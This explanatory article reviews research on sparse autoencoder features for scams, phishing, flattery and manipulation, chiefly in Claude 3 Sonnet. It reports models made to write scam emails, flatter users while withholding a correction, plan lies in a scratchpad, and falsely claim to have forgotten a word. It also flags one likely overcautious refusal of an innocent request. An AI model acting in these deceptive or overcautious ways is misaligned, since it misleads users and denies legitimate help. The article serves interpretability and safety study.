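# Sparse autoencoder features for scams, social engineering, flattery and emotional manipulation

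## How sparse autoencoders find features, and what counts as manipulation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to split that activity into parts a person can name, called features. Researchers have used SAEs to find features in language models for landmarks, Arabic script and bugs in code, as well as for scam emails, phishing, flattery and covert influence. These last four matter for AI safety because they might show that a model is starting to deceive or flatter someone before its reply makes this obvious. Researchers have studied flattery much more than scams and con artistry, for which the published evidence is thin. They don't yet know whether a model represents manipulation as something different from honest argument, or only represents the topics and tones that tend to go with it.

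### From activations to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Later layers take only these activations as input.

Reading an activation one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a tiny model with a single layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. The likely cause, which is still a hypothesis, is superposition, in which a network holds more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, that is, its own direction in the space of activations. These directions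 have to overlap, since there are more of them than the space has dimensions. It is usually still possible to work out which concepts are present, because any one stretch of text involves only a few.

An SAE does the working out. Its encoder takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

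The weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the offset $b_i$ are learned, and the ReLU function turns any negative result into zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, plus a constant:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

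$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every feature in use, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this version to Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model from Anthropic. Without the factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, the length of the direction, the SAE could shrink the strengths, lengthen the directions and get the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K strongest features for each activation, as *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) explains in its primer on the method. An SAE's full set of learned features is called its dictionary.

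A toy example shows what the penalty does. The activation has only three numbers, $\mathbf{x} = (1.3,\ 2.0,\ 1.6)$, and the dictionary has four features with invented names. Each feature's direction has length 1, and the decoder's constant is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder result before ReLU | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for money | (1, 0, 0) | −0.1 | 0 |
| Urgency | (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
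| Praise | (0, 0, 1) | −0.35 | 0 |
| Charity appeal | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The decoder adds 2.0 × (0, 1, 0) to 2.0 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) and gets (1.2, 2.0, 1.6), which misses the first number by 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is 0.01 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 0.41. An encoder with other weights could have reproduced the activation exactly, using 1.3 of "request for money", 2.0 of "urgency" and 1.6 of "praise", but its loss would be higher, at 0 + 0.1 × 4.9 = 0.49. Training therefore favors the encoding with two features and a small error. Whether "charity appeal" gets its own feature or is split into its parts depends partly on the penalty and the dictionary size, as well as on the model.

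In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, out of dictionaries of about 1 million to 34 million features. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. If a dictionary has no feature for romance scams, for example, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

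### Labels, clamping and the simpler methods

A new feature has only an index in a list. To label it, researchers show a language model the texts on which the feature is strongest, next to texts on which it is weak, and ask what the first group has in common. They can score the label by having a language model mark further texts for the concept and comparing those marks with how strong the feature is on each text.

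Arabic script makes a good test of a feature's label because a program can identify it from the characters alone. In the tiny model, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active. The share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where it was strongly active, so the label "Arabic script" is specific, at least at high activations. The feature does less well on sensitivity, which is how reliably it is active when the script is present. It stayed off on some instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", where a neighbouring feature was active instead. Templeton and colleagues measured specificity by having a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly 1,000 activations per feature on a scale from 0 to 3, and reported more difficulty with sensitivity.

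No such program exists for flattery or fraud. A label can be wrong about what turns a feature on, or right only about the strongest examples. The texts used to write the labels also differ from the setting people care about. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they came from two public datasets and included none of the formatted conversations between a person and the assistant that Anthropic used to fine-tune the model.

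A label also leaves out what the feature does. A feature might respond reliably to something and then have no effect at all on the output. To find out, researchers use steering: they change the activations along a direction while the model runs and watch the text that comes out. Clamping is the form of steering that goes with SAEs, and it works like this:

1. Run the model up to the layer on which the SAE was trained, and compute the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
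2. Set aside the error, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
3. Replace one feature's strength with a chosen value $c$ and rebuild the activation.
4. Add the error back, and run the remaining layers on the result.

Because the error is added back unchanged, the operation reduces to $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$. In the toy case, suppose "urgency" never rose above 2.0 in the training data and someone clamps it at five times that maximum. The activation becomes (1.3, 10.0, 1.6), and the first number still includes the 0.1 that the SAE failed to capture.

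Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token, mostly to values between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Interesting results typically needed values outside the range seen in the data. They attributed this to changing one feature alone when several related features would normally rise together. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically repeated a single token. So a successful clamp usually shows what a feature can do at activations that ordinary text doesn't produce.

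Simpler methods can also detect a concept or steer a model with it. A probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one concept in a model's activations. A steering vector is the average activation over texts that show the concept minus the average over texts that don't, and it is added to the model's activations as it runs. Templeton and colleagues built steering vectors from one or two examples for seven concepts on which clamping features had worked. The vectors did about as well as the features for two concepts but failed to steer usefully for the other five, including sycophancy. They acknowledged that with more examples the vectors might match or beat the features.

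Larger comparisons have since gone against SAEs on this point, and Peng and colleagues review two of them. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, and those built on SAE features did not beat those built on the raw activations. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that prompting and fine-tuning both steered a model better than SAE features did. The classification result is not very surprising, since a reconstruction holds less information than the original. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are useful for a different task, finding concepts that nobody thought to specify. This seems right, and it affects how to read the findings on scams and flattery. Someone who already knows they want a flattery detector should probably train a probe. A flattery feature is interesting because it appeared in the SAE's dictionary without anyone specifying flattery in advance.

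### Three claims about one feature

Suppose that a dictionary contains a feature with the label "phishing". At least three different claims might follow, and each needs its own evidence.

- **Recognition.** The feature is active when the text contains phishing or talks about it.
- **Causal effect.** Turning the feature up makes the model write phishing emails.
- **Engagement.** The model is itself phishing someone, with nobody steering it.

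Templeton and colleagues warn against confusing these. For example, they distinguish between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world".

Their work on a feature for errors in code shows the limits of good evidence. The feature was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. This is careful evidence that the feature recognises errors in code. When they clamped it to three times its maximum on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum on broken code, the model printed the output that the program would have given without the bug. These results are evidence that the feature affects what the model writes. None of this is evidence about whether Claude 3 Sonnet was putting bugs into its users'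 programs.

A feature with an alarming name can also be active when the model is doing nothing harmful. "Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that features for dangerous AI became active when Claude 3 Sonnet was asked about itself, and notes that this could be quite innocent, since a model may draw on the concept of harmful AI to explain that it was trained to be harmless. Similarly, a phishing feature should be active when an assistant warns a pensioner about a phishing email. Clamping a feature doesn't show how the model ordinarily behaves either. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a scam email when its scam email feature was clamped, but refused to write it otherwise.

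To support the claim that a model is engaging in manipulation, researchers would have to find the feature active while the model writes its own reply without steering, and show that the reply is manipulative using evidence other than the feature. Ideally, they would also show that turning the feature down makes the reply less manipulative. Judging the reply independently of the feature requires a definition of manipulation.

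### Persuasion, manipulation and their relatives

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) covers the first four terms below. The other two have their ordinary meanings, and the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does | A poster for a blood drive |
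| Rational persuasion | Influence through reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject, with the goal in the open | A surveyor shows a buyer photographs of the damp and advises against the house |
| Manipulation | Influence that bypasses or undermines a person's ability to reason about a choice | An estate agent invents a rival bidder |
| Coercion | Forcibly cutting down the options a person has | A landlord threatens to change the locks |
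| Social engineering | Tricking or pressing a person into giving up money, access or information | A caller who claims to be from the IT department asks for a password |
| Sycophancy | Telling people what they want to hear, by agreeing with them or praising them beyond what is warranted | A tutor calls a weak essay brilliant |

On this account, manipulation is a kind of persuasion, and deception, or deliberately causing false beliefs, is a kind of manipulation. Social engineering is defined by the attacker's goal, so it doesn't fit within any one of these categories. It can involve deception, as with a fake invoice, or something closer to coercion, as with a demand for money under threat of releasing private photographs.

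Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by how the influence works, whether or not it succeeds. They measured it in an experiment with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, investments or food supplements. In one version, the model was told to use manipulative tactics. In another, it was given a covert goal but told not to deceive. A language model then checked the policy conversations for eight cues, such as appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and "false urgency or scarcity". At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under the first set of instructions and 8.8% under the second. More cues did not reliably influence more people, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief.

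A rival definition makes secrecy the test. For Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, AI manipulation is a system covertly steering a person's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective that is hidden from them. The two definitions often agree, but the DeepMind experiment itself shows where they part. In the version with a covert goal and no instruction to manipulate, the model was steering people toward an undisclosed objective throughout, so by the secrecy test the whole conversation was manipulative. The cue count found something wrong with about one reply in eleven. Conversely, a charity that says openly that it wants a donation, and then invents a deadline to get it, passes the secrecy test and fails DeepMind's. (An adviser with a hidden commission who gives only true and relevant reasons falls awkwardly between the two, because DeepMind's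 rational persuasion requires open goals as well as good evidence.)

DeepMind's definition is also hard to apply because it requires the manipulator to get round a person's reasoning "deliberately", and nobody knows how to establish intent in a language model. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) keeps the core of the definition but treats manipulation as a property of a model's outputs and makes no claim about the model's intentions. This is the practical choice for sorting the texts that activate a feature, because a feature responds to text. How a message influences its reader is at least partly visible in the text, whereas a hidden objective often is not.

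Sycophancy fits the definition of manipulation least well. Smith and colleagues list flattery among manipulative tactics, and describe sycophancy as validating people in ways that reinforce their existing judgments. But flattery is not among DeepMind's eight cues, and a model may flatter without any aim, because its training rewarded agreeable answers. Evidence about a flattery feature is therefore not necessarily evidence about manipulation.

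Nor is evidence about urgency or strong emotion. Consider two emails. The first comes from a nursery:

> There is a gas leak in the kitchen and we have moved the children to the church hall. Ana is frightened and asking for you. Please come as soon as you can. If you want to check, ring us on the usual number.

The second claims to come from a bank:

> Someone is emptying your mother's account and you have ten minutes to stop it. Do not ring the branch, because the thieves are listening. Reply with the code we have just texted you.

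Both press the reader to act at once, and both work on fear for a relative. If the leak is real, though, it gives the parent a reason to hurry, the fear is proportionate, and the parent can phone to check. In the second email the deadline is false, and the order not to ring the branch blocks the quickest way of finding that out. Fraud doesn't need urgency, since a friendly note from a "supplier" with new bank details and the words "no rush" can also trick someone into paying. DeepMind rightly includes the word "false" in the name of its cue for urgency, but the names of the cues for fear and guilt have no such qualifier, so anyone counting cues has to decide whether the nursery's email is a hit.

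A feature that responds to urgent appeals would be active on both emails. To claim that a feature tracks manipulation, researchers would need to show that it activates differently on the two emails in pairs like this one, matched for urgency and emotion. Even then, the feature could not detect manipulation that depends only on who sent the email. If a kidnapper sent the nursery's email word for word, it would be manipulation, but a model that read it with no other context would compute the same activations.

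## Scam email and phishing features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The most detailed report of a scam feature is Templeton and colleagues' May 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic had released two months earlier and has since superseded. The team also posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, so a copy with that date doesn't describe a newer experiment. Two of the features relate to email fraud. The paper includes a few of the texts that activate the one labelled "Scam emails" and a single steering example, but it gives only a label for the other, which concerns phishing.

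### How the team searched

Nobody can read through 34 million features, so the team needed ways to search them. Their main method was to write a prompt about a concept, run the model on it, and look at the labels of the features most active on a chosen token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features included one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Even a well-chosen prompt therefore turns up features for the concept's wording and general topic along with features for the concept itself.

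To separate these, they used sets of prompts, keeping the features that were active on every prompt in a set and often discarding any that were also active on "negative" prompts, which lacked the concept. The choice of negatives strongly affects which features remain. For example, a search for a scam feature might use three scam emails as the positive set. If the negatives are recipes, features for money, email and urgency will all remain. If the negatives are genuine invoices and a real plea from a stranded relative, most of those features should be eliminated.

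Another method, attribution, works backwards from the output. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. For two candidates A and B with logits $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$a_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\left(\ell_A - \ell_B\right)$$

The gradient measures how quickly the gap between the two scores changes as the activation changes, so $a_i$ estimates how much of the gap turning the feature off would remove. In two worked examples, Templeton and colleagues found that attributions correlated with the measured effect of turning features off at about 0.81, compared with 0.12 for the features' activation strengths. In a question about the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was the 70th strongest but among the five with the largest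 effect on the answer.

The team also used attribution to study refusals. When someone asked how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" was a general one for harm, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence. They don't report the same analysis for any request involving a scam, and they don't say how they found the scam email feature. Any negative prompts they may have used to find it are not in the paper, so the search is not evidence that the feature distinguishes scams from honest requests for money.

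### The scam email feature

The feature's index is 34M/15460472, or number 15,460,472 in the 34-million-feature dictionary. Its label in an appendix is "Contents of scam/spam emails"; Claude wrote most of the labels there. The paper includes five fragments from the 20 texts on which the feature was strongest. One offers a transfer of 41 million dollars through "my barrister". Two come from people chatting about suspicious emails they have received, one of whom calls a message "spammy". The other two open like scam letters but come right after what look like forum usernames, so they are probably parodies.

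The fragments are good evidence that the feature responds both to scam text and to discussion of scams. But they come almost entirely from one genre, the advance-fee fraud, in which a stranger promises a fortune and then asks for a payment to release it. This is about the easiest kind of fraud to recognise. None of the five resembles a fake invoice, a romance scam or a message from a "boss" who needs gift cards. The feature may respond to those too, but the printed examples don't show whether it does.

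Another problem is that the label "scam/spam" combines two different things. Spam is unsolicited bulk mail, much of it advertising for real products, while a scam tries to cheat someone and may be a single letter written for one victim. A feature that is active on both might be responding to tone, or to the sort of message that ends up in a junk folder. A filter built on it could block a shop's newsletter and miss a carefully written scam. The label alone doesn't show whether the feature mixes the two or Claude worded the description loosely.

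### What one steering example shows

The team prompted Claude 3 Sonnet with "Write an email asking someone to send money to me." The model refused on the grounds that such an email would be unethical and potentially illegal without a legitimate reason, and that requesting money under false pretences is fraud. When the team clamped the scam feature to ten times its observed maximum, the model wrote an email with the subject "Urgent Request for Funds". In it, the sender claims to be in a dire situation because of unforeseen circumstances, asks for an immediate transfer of $1,000,000, and promises to repay it with interest.

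Templeton and colleagues conclude that clamping the scam email feature can make the model write a scam email that its harmlessness training would ordinarily prevent. That description is fair, but the prompt contains no reference to fraud, and a student who needs help with her rent could have typed it. The default refusal looks like a mistake, and a model less prone to refusing would have written some sort of email asking for money without steering.

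The clamp both got the model past a refusal and changed the content of the email. The first effect may have had little to do with fraud, since clamping an unrelated feature hard enough might also disrupt a refusal. One control would be to clamp a gardening feature, for example, to ten times its maximum and try the same prompt. To isolate the effect on content, one could apply the original clamp to a request that the model already grants, such as an email asking a flatmate for her half of the gas bill, and see whether the email becomes a scam. The paper reports neither test.

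The email also isn't much like the texts that activate the feature. It doesn't promise a fortune or mention a made-up barrister, and it reads more like a begging letter. It can reasonably be called a scam because it urgently demands a million dollars from an unnamed recipient without saying why, which an honest person wouldn't do. But nothing in the text is identifiably false, so the example is weaker evidence of deception than the feature's name suggests.

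The default refusal also discusses fraud, so the scam feature may well have been active while the model was declining to help. In ordinary use, recognising a scam should make a well-trained assistant more likely to refuse, much as the general harm feature contributed to "cannot" in the methamphetamine case. With the scam feature at ten times its maximum, however, the model complied. The same feature could have both effects at different strengths. If so, a monitor that used this feature to detect scamming would also raise alarms when the model refused.

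Turning the feature off would help show what role it plays. Clamping it to zero has no effect where it is already zero, so the first step would be to check whether it is active on the prompt. If it is, and turning it off makes the model write a polite request for money instead of refusing, then the feature was contributing to the refusal. A separate test would turn the feature off in a model that someone has already tricked into writing scams and check whether the scams become less convincing or less frequent. The paper reports no results from either test for this feature.

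Templeton and colleagues did not measure how often the scam feature is active on genuine payment requests, which matters especially because most email is legitimate. They graded specificity for four other features with straightforward interpretations: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. They also did not estimate how many real scams the scam feature would miss, report a success rate for clamping it over a range of prompts and strengths, or include it among the seven cases in their comparison with steering vectors. They write that their work doesn't show any of the features to be actually useful for safety, only that many are plausibly useful.

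### Phishing as a security topic

The phishing feature, 1M/947328, comes from the smallest of the three dictionaries and is labeled "Descriptions of phishing or spoofing attacks". Spoofing means forging the apparent source of a message or website. The word "descriptions" suggests that the feature responds more to news reports and security advice than to the attacks themselves. The paper contains no steering experiment with this feature.

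In the appendix, Templeton and colleagues list the phishing feature under software exploits and vulnerabilities, next to a feature for backdoors in code. They list the scam email feature under dangerous or criminal behavior. A third heading, for deception and social manipulation, includes a feature for people fooling or tricking others, but neither of the email features. These groupings are limited evidence about the model, because people chose the headings. Still, phishing is a form of social engineering, and if the phishing feature responds mainly to computer security vocabulary, it would probably activate on an article about forged login pages but not on the transcript of a friendly phone call that tricks someone into revealing the same password.

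All three dictionaries describe activations at the same middle layer, so one could easily test how the phishing feature, the scam feature and the features for tricking people relate by computing the angles between their directions. "Scaling Monosemanticity" maps the neighborhoods of features for the Golden Gate Bridge, immunology and inner conflict in this way, but it doesn't discuss the neighborhood of either email feature.

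### Later evidence from other models

Researchers have since found scam features in other models, usually with even less testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a public release of SAEs and related tools for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The announcement illustrates them with an "Online scams and fraudulent emails feature". The highlighted text includes "Nigerian Prince" and "defrauding", but also "discounted" and "spot a scam", a phrase that belongs in advice to potential victims. The picture therefore shows a feature that is active on the topic of scams, much like the one in Claude 3 Sonnet. The caption's description of it as showing how the model is determining that an email may be fraudulent is an overstatement. Google DeepMind gives no accuracy figures or steering results for the feature.

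Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has many more examples. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B is labeled "references to scams and fraudulent online behavior". It raises the model's scores for the words "scammers", "scams" and "scam", along with several unrelated code fragments. But it is active on 0.347% of tokens, or about one in 290, and ordinary text surely doesn't mention scams that often. The label probably fits only the strongest activations. This is to be expected with a small dictionary. This one has 16,384 features, of which 131 are active on an average token, so the average feature is active on 0.8% of tokens.

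A feature in Gemma 3 27B looks more selective. Neuronpedia labels it "phishing emails and websites", and it is active on about one token in 50,000. However, nobody has scored this label, and another feature in the same dictionary, labeled "Ph.D. and phishing", is a reason for caution. That feature almost certainly tracks spelling, because the two terms have little in common except their first two letters, and "Ph" is among the tokens it promotes most. A search of the dictionary's labels for "phishing" would return both features.

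Labels can also leave it unclear whether a feature represents a word or the thing it stands for. For a feature in GPT-2 Small, an early and much smaller model from OpenAI, Neuronpedia shows one automatic label that reads "the word 'scam'" and another that reads "references to various types of scams". This matters for detection because scammers rarely use the word. It is also no clearer than in Claude 3 Sonnet whether phishing belongs with scams or with online security threats. On Neuronpedia, the label of a second feature in Gemma 2 9B groups phishing with online security threats, while the label of one in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B puts "scams and phishing schemes" together. Another Llama feature promotes "manipulation", "fraudulent" and "cheating", according to Neuronpedia. It might represent dishonest influence in general, but it also promotes "practices", so it could as easily represent market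 manipulation and other business misconduct.

There is even less evidence that anyone has used such features in practice. A short search of the literature found no phishing or fraud classifier built on SAE features or on probes, although one may exist. Recent work on detection mostly relies on the language model's written verdict alone. *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) compares four models on this task. *Improving Phishing Email Detection Performance of Small Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes small models on examples with explanations, combines several of them, and reports results that match or beat those of models with tens of times more parameters. Given these methods, there is little need to build a phishing filter out of SAE features. The features would be more useful for detecting when a model is itself writing a scam, but the published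 evidence is weakest for that use.

The closest study of a model's internals is *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026). It examines attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, in a model that the researchers had fine-tuned to detect phishing. They made a single change to a legitimate email, such as adding a suspicious link, a generic greeting or urgent language, and compared how each head behaved on the two versions. One head in the model's second layer responded so clearly to links that they named it the "Suspicious Link Detector". Another component responded to the grammar of threats.

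Pairs like these are more useful than top-activating texts because only the cue changes, so they show which cues a head responds to. Showing that the model's verdict depends on the head would also require switching the head off and checking whether the verdict changes. A head that responds to an added urgent sentence may be detecting only urgency, which is also present in the nursery's honest email.

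## Flattery, influence and ulterior-motive features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Con artists often begin by winning someone's trust, partly through flattery and claims of shared experience. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for both, along with several for influence, hidden motives and trickery. The paper includes a steering example for only one of the nine features below, and for five of them it gives only a label.

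| Feature | Index | Activating texts printed | Steering example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic praise | 1M/847723 | Five | One |
| Sarcastic praise | 34M/19415708 | Five | None |
| Empathy, or "yeah, me too" | 34M/19922975 | Five | None |
| Exaggerated descriptions of products | 34M/31749434 | None | None |
| Influence and manipulation | 34M/21750411 | Five | None |
| Getting close to someone for an ulterior motive | 34M/25694321 | None | None |
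| Seeming benign but being dangerous | 1M/705666 | None | None |
| Fooling, tricking or deceiving others | 34M/25989927 | None | None |
| Opinion, argument or stance | 34M/12576250 | None | None |

### Praise and empathy

The five texts that most activate the sycophantic praise feature are grovelling. One is a toast to the "most popular Emperor Nero", in another a speaker assures a master that his wisdom is unquestionable, and in a third someone is addressed as "your Czarness". They read like film and television dialogue, and several are lines that an underling speaks to a ruler. "Sycophantic" is a fair word for them, but none shows anyone agreeing with a mistaken opinion or overpraising a weak essay, which is what people worry about in an AI assistant.

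The feature may respond to those cases too. It may also respond to sincere praise, or simply to the way people address royalty in films. Two more texts would help tell these apart. In one, a coach tells a sprinter in plain words that she has just run the best race of her life. In the other, a herald announces, without any compliment, that His Majesty will see the ambassador now.

The sarcastic praise feature responds to much the same vocabulary, used with the opposite intent. Most of its fragments look like forum comments, such as "Quick, give us more of your amazing market insight!" Templeton and colleagues group this feature under sycophancy, which is odd, because sarcasm tells people what they don't want to hear. Their appendix describes it as "Insincere or sarcastic praise", which blurs an important difference, because a sarcastic commenter, unlike a flatterer, expects everyone to see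 through the compliment.

A detector that confuses flattery with sarcasm would flag many rude forum posts, so it would be useful to know whether Claude 3 Sonnet represents them differently. Finding two features isn't enough to show this, because they come from dictionaries of different sizes, and the praise feature, from the smaller one, may also be active on sarcastic compliments. Someone could check whether it is by measuring its activation on the forum comments.

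In the empathy feature's fragments, characters say they share something with the person they are talking to, as in "I'm an orphan too" and "I have braces, too". All five fragments contain "too", "also" or "either", so the feature might be tracking this grammatical pattern rather than empathy. If so, it would be active on "I'll have the soup, too" and inactive when one person says "My father died in the spring" and another answers "Mine went in the autumn".

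People also ordinarily make friends by finding common ground. This becomes deceptive when the claimed similarity is false, as when a con artist invents a dead brother to match the victim's. A chatbot that claims to have braces is also saying something false. Although the empathy feature's examples are harmless, strong activation in an assistant's own replies might therefore help detect invented experiences. The paper doesn't report on this use.

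The feature for exaggerated descriptions is probably the least relevant to fraud, because its label begins with "Obviously" and few people believe obvious exaggeration. People are much more likely to believe a false claim that doctors have tested a mattress than a claim that it will change their life.

### "Stop and smell the roses"

In the paper's one steering example for praise, a person tells Claude 3 Sonnet that they came up with a new saying, "Stop and smell the roses", and asks what it thinks. Without steering, the model replies that the saying is a well-known idiom dating back to at least the 1800s, explains what it means, and adds that it is a good one even though the person didn't invent it.

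With the sycophantic praise feature clamped to five times its observed maximum, the model calls the saying "brilliant and insightful" and predicts that it will enter the annals of history. It tells the person "You are an unmatched genius and I am humbled in your presence!" (The figure gives the feature's index as 1M/844723, while the main text has 1M/847723. This is almost certainly a misprint, but both numbers are valid in a dictionary of about a million features, so a reader who looks up the wrong one will find a different feature.)

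At least on this prompt, the feature affects the model's output in roughly the way its label suggests. This is better evidence than the scam email example because the steered response closely resembles the texts that activate the feature, while the steered email didn't much resemble the texts for its feature. The example also involves a chat with an assistant, a format that was missing from the SAE's training data.

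However, the clamp both added praise and removed the correction. The missing correction is more serious, because the person leaves the conversation with a false belief that the unsteered model would have corrected. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic calls the result "flowery deception". That may be accurate, but the clamp may instead have disrupted the model's recall of where the saying comes from. One could test this by keeping the clamp on and asking about the saying's history in a new conversation where nobody claims to have invented it. If the model still dates it to the 1800s, the flattering reply contradicts a fact that the model can recall under the same clamp.

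The strength of the clamp matters too. Most people would notice something wrong if a chatbot called them an unmatched genius, but they are less likely to notice when it tells them that a flawed business plan looks promising. One example at five times the maximum can't show whether a weaker clamp would mislead people without sounding like flattery. A more informative experiment would raise the feature gradually from zero and record when the correction disappears and when readers begin to find the praise excessive. If the correction disappears first, the model can mislead people at the strengths in between without sounding like a flatterer.

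Anthropic concludes that the feature's presence means Claude could be sycophantic, not that it will be. The paper doesn't report whether the feature is active when the model flatters someone without being steered, or whether turning it down makes the model more candid.

### Influence, hidden motives and trickery

The paper's label for the influence feature is "Influence / manipulation", but "winning someone's favor" would better describe most of its activating texts. One is a question about how people who work from home can stay on their boss's radar. Another is the old advice that the way to a man's heart is through his stomach. In a third, someone who wants to get back on a bureau chief's good side is told to throw another house party. The other two, which are darker, describe getting more adept at "getting into people's heads" and saying anything to get into another person's good graces.

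The fragments share the goal of making someone think well of you, but differ in the means. Cooking someone dinner isn't manipulation, because it doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning. Staying on a boss's radar might be, if it involves taking credit for a colleague's work, but it might just mean sending a weekly summary. A feature that tracks the shared goal would be active on both honest and dishonest attempts. The fragments also lack much of what people normally mean by manipulation, such as threats, false deadlines and appeals to guilt. And they mostly discuss how to influence someone else, whereas a manipulative message is an attempt to influence its reader.

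Templeton and colleagues write that the features in this group "really do seem to induce a corresponding behavior", but their example uses a different feature, one for secrecy or discreetness (1M/268551). When they clamped it to five times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet used a scratchpad, a space for writing out its reasoning, to plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. The texts that activate the secrecy feature are also mixed, and include a mention of black ops and a suggestion that a donor could have helped a synagogue under a pseudonym. A feature with some innocent examples can therefore have a harmful effect when clamped. Turning up the influence feature might make the model manipulative, or it might make the model give tips on getting noticed at work.

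The ulterior-motive feature comes closest to con artistry, since a romance scammer gets close to someone with an ulterior motive. But its label would also fit a spy, an undercover police officer or a comedy character who befriends a girl to meet her brother. The label "Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" could apply to things other than people, such as a calm sea or a poisonous mushroom. The trickery feature's label begins with "Descriptions of people", which suggests that the feature responds to stories about deception. Templeton and colleagues find such features unsurprising, because the model's training data surely included countless stories of betrayal and of "sycophantic yes-men".

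The feature that the paper labels "Treacherous turns" (34M/29589962) may be more relevant to fraud than its name suggests. The term comes from AI safety and describes a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. However, the feature's activating texts are mostly about ordinary business and law, including a bait-and-switch by a company's buyer, a platform that brings in ads once it is dominant, and a prosecutor who can go back on a deal after the defendant has confessed. In each case someone gains trust or cooperation and then changes the terms, as many con artists do. The feature may not be active while a con is still going well, because the appendix describes it as people exposing their true goals after a triggering event.

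A person's hidden motive may leave no trace in the messages a model reads, but a hidden motive may be easier to detect when it is the model's own. Suppose an operator instructs an assistant to befriend lonely customers and then sell them insurance. The instruction is in the assistant's context, so the ulterior-motive feature could in principle be active from the assistant's first friendly message. One could compare the feature's activation in this assistant and in one with no sales instruction, making both write the same opening message word for word. Any difference would have to come from the instructions. It might still reflect only that the model had recently read about a hidden motive, so a further test would be to turn the feature down and see whether the assistant stops pursuing the sale.

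The paper does examine one untruthful reply that the model gave without steering. The team asked Claude 3 Sonnet to "forget" a word, and it claimed to have done so, which its architecture makes impossible. Just before the reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. Clamping this feature to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. This example is useful because the reply is false regardless of how anyone interprets the features. But the team amplified the conflict and honesty features, and didn't report whether the trickery feature was active or the effect of turning it down. Falsely claiming to have forgotten a word is also very different from trying to con someone.

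### An argument feature in a list about deception

The appendix's list for deception and social manipulation includes the trickery and ulterior-motive features, along with one labeled "Text expressing an opinion, argument or stance on a topic". The researchers chose the list's headings and describe its entries only as potentially relevant to safety, so this feature's inclusion isn't evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet treats argument as a kind of manipulation. They may have included it because persuasion can be misused.

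The list also doesn't show that the model separates manipulation from argument. The dictionary has different features for opinionated text and for descriptions of trickery, but these are different topics, and a manipulative essay also expresses an opinion. The table shows what the two labels predict for three invented texts.

| Text | Opinion feature | Trickery feature |
|---|---|---|
| A letter to a newspaper that argues for a bypass, with real accident figures | Active | Inactive |
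| The same letter with invented figures | Active | Unclear |
| A court report about a man who sold fake concert tickets | Inactive | Active |

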